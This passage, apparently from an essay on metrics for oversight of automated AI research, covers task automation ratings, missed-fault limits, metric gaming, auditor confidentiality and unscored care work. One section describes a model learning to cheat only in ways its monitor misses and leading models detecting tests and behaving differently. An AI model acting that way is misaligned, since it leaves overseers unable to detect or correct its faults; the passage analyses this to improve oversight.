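A company could look for such a difference by testing models on both kinds of research task, although most existing tests cover software engineering. Surveying its staff would be quicker, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR noted about Anthropic's survey.

To track research tasks separately, a company first needs a list of them. O*NET is too vague. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to develop "solutions involving computer hardware and software," which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than 60 tasks, such as monitoring a training run for problems, and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each. A 4 means AI does most of the task while a person supervises, corrects and approves, and a 5 means people have little or no involvement.

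Epoch's researchers acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that automated research may involve tasks that people don't do today. The ratings also don't measure how well oversight works. A task gets a 4 whether its supervisor catches every mistake or none, so a company would also have to record the share of mistakes the supervisor catches.

None of these numbers determines when a company should slow down. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that Chan and colleagues don't define a level at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic has published figures on productivity, AI's role in development, and its ability to oversee agents and intervene in what they do. But it has not proposed what values would trigger limits, and none of the figures measures how well its staff understand the research.

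Once a company has an estimate of missed faults, it can easily turn a limit on them into a limit on output. If the company in the example would tolerate at most 50 missed faults a day, its 240 daily checks would allow about 1,190 outputs. To produce more, it would need more review or better agents. Choosing how many missed faults to tolerate is harder, because that depends on how much harm they do and who bears it.

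### Gaming, training and secrecy

When a number affects someone's bonus or the release of a product, people try to improve the number, as the managers at Heinz did with their earnings. Reviewers whose pay depends on catching planted errors may learn to recognize the template behind the fake invoices. An AI company can reduce its count of subversion incidents by looking for them less.

This is a better argument against relying on one number than against measuring at all. Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together so that some can compensate for the weaknesses of others. For example, a company that stopped looking for subversion would report fewer incidents, but it might find more defects months later. An outside auditor could also plant the errors and base them on recent real failures to make them harder to recognize.

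AI systems can learn from oversight tests too, and this is harder to prevent. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's attempts to cheat, and the developer penalizes the model in training whenever it gets caught. The model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only in ways the monitor misses. In both cases the monitor stops raising alarms, so the developer can't tell from its record which happened.

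Developers can keep a second monitor, or a set of planted errors, out of training and use it only for measurement. But if they adjust the model each time it fails this held-out test and release it once it passes, they are selecting for models that pass, even though the test was never in the training data. The test gradually becomes less useful, and they have to replace it. Chan and colleagues add that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary work.

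The most useful figures come from inside companies, which have reasons to keep them secret. A breakdown of the attacks a monitor misses would help an attacker, and details of computing use would interest competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest showing some metrics only to auditors or government officials, or having governments collect confidential reports and combine them into industry totals. Outsiders can estimate some metrics, such as headcount and computing use, from public sources, but these are among the least informative about whether review works.

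Industry totals keep each company's figures private, but they also hide the worst performers. If four companies each let through 10 faults per thousand outputs and a fifth lets through 110, the average is 30, which is no company's actual rate. An auditor with access to each company's figures could publish whether each one was below an agreed limit. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would know which company to ask about.

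Some of the omitted work is better left unscored. To grade how well a nurse or an AI system comforts a dying woman, someone would have to record their conversations and decide in advance what counts as comfort. She might reasonably object to being part of a test in the last week of her life. A hospital can look for neglect less intrusively, for example by checking whether patients see the same nurse from day to day and how long their calls go unanswered, though these figures won't show whether the nurse was kind.

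Care that isn't scored may lose out to work that is. A hospital that can show how well an AI writes care plans, but has no figure for the time nurses spend with patients, may cut the nurses' time first. The four-field record could show the omission next to the score, but a manager under pressure to save money could still ignore it. Recording nurses' hours with patients would help more, because the hospital could then see when those hours fell and ask patients what they had lost.
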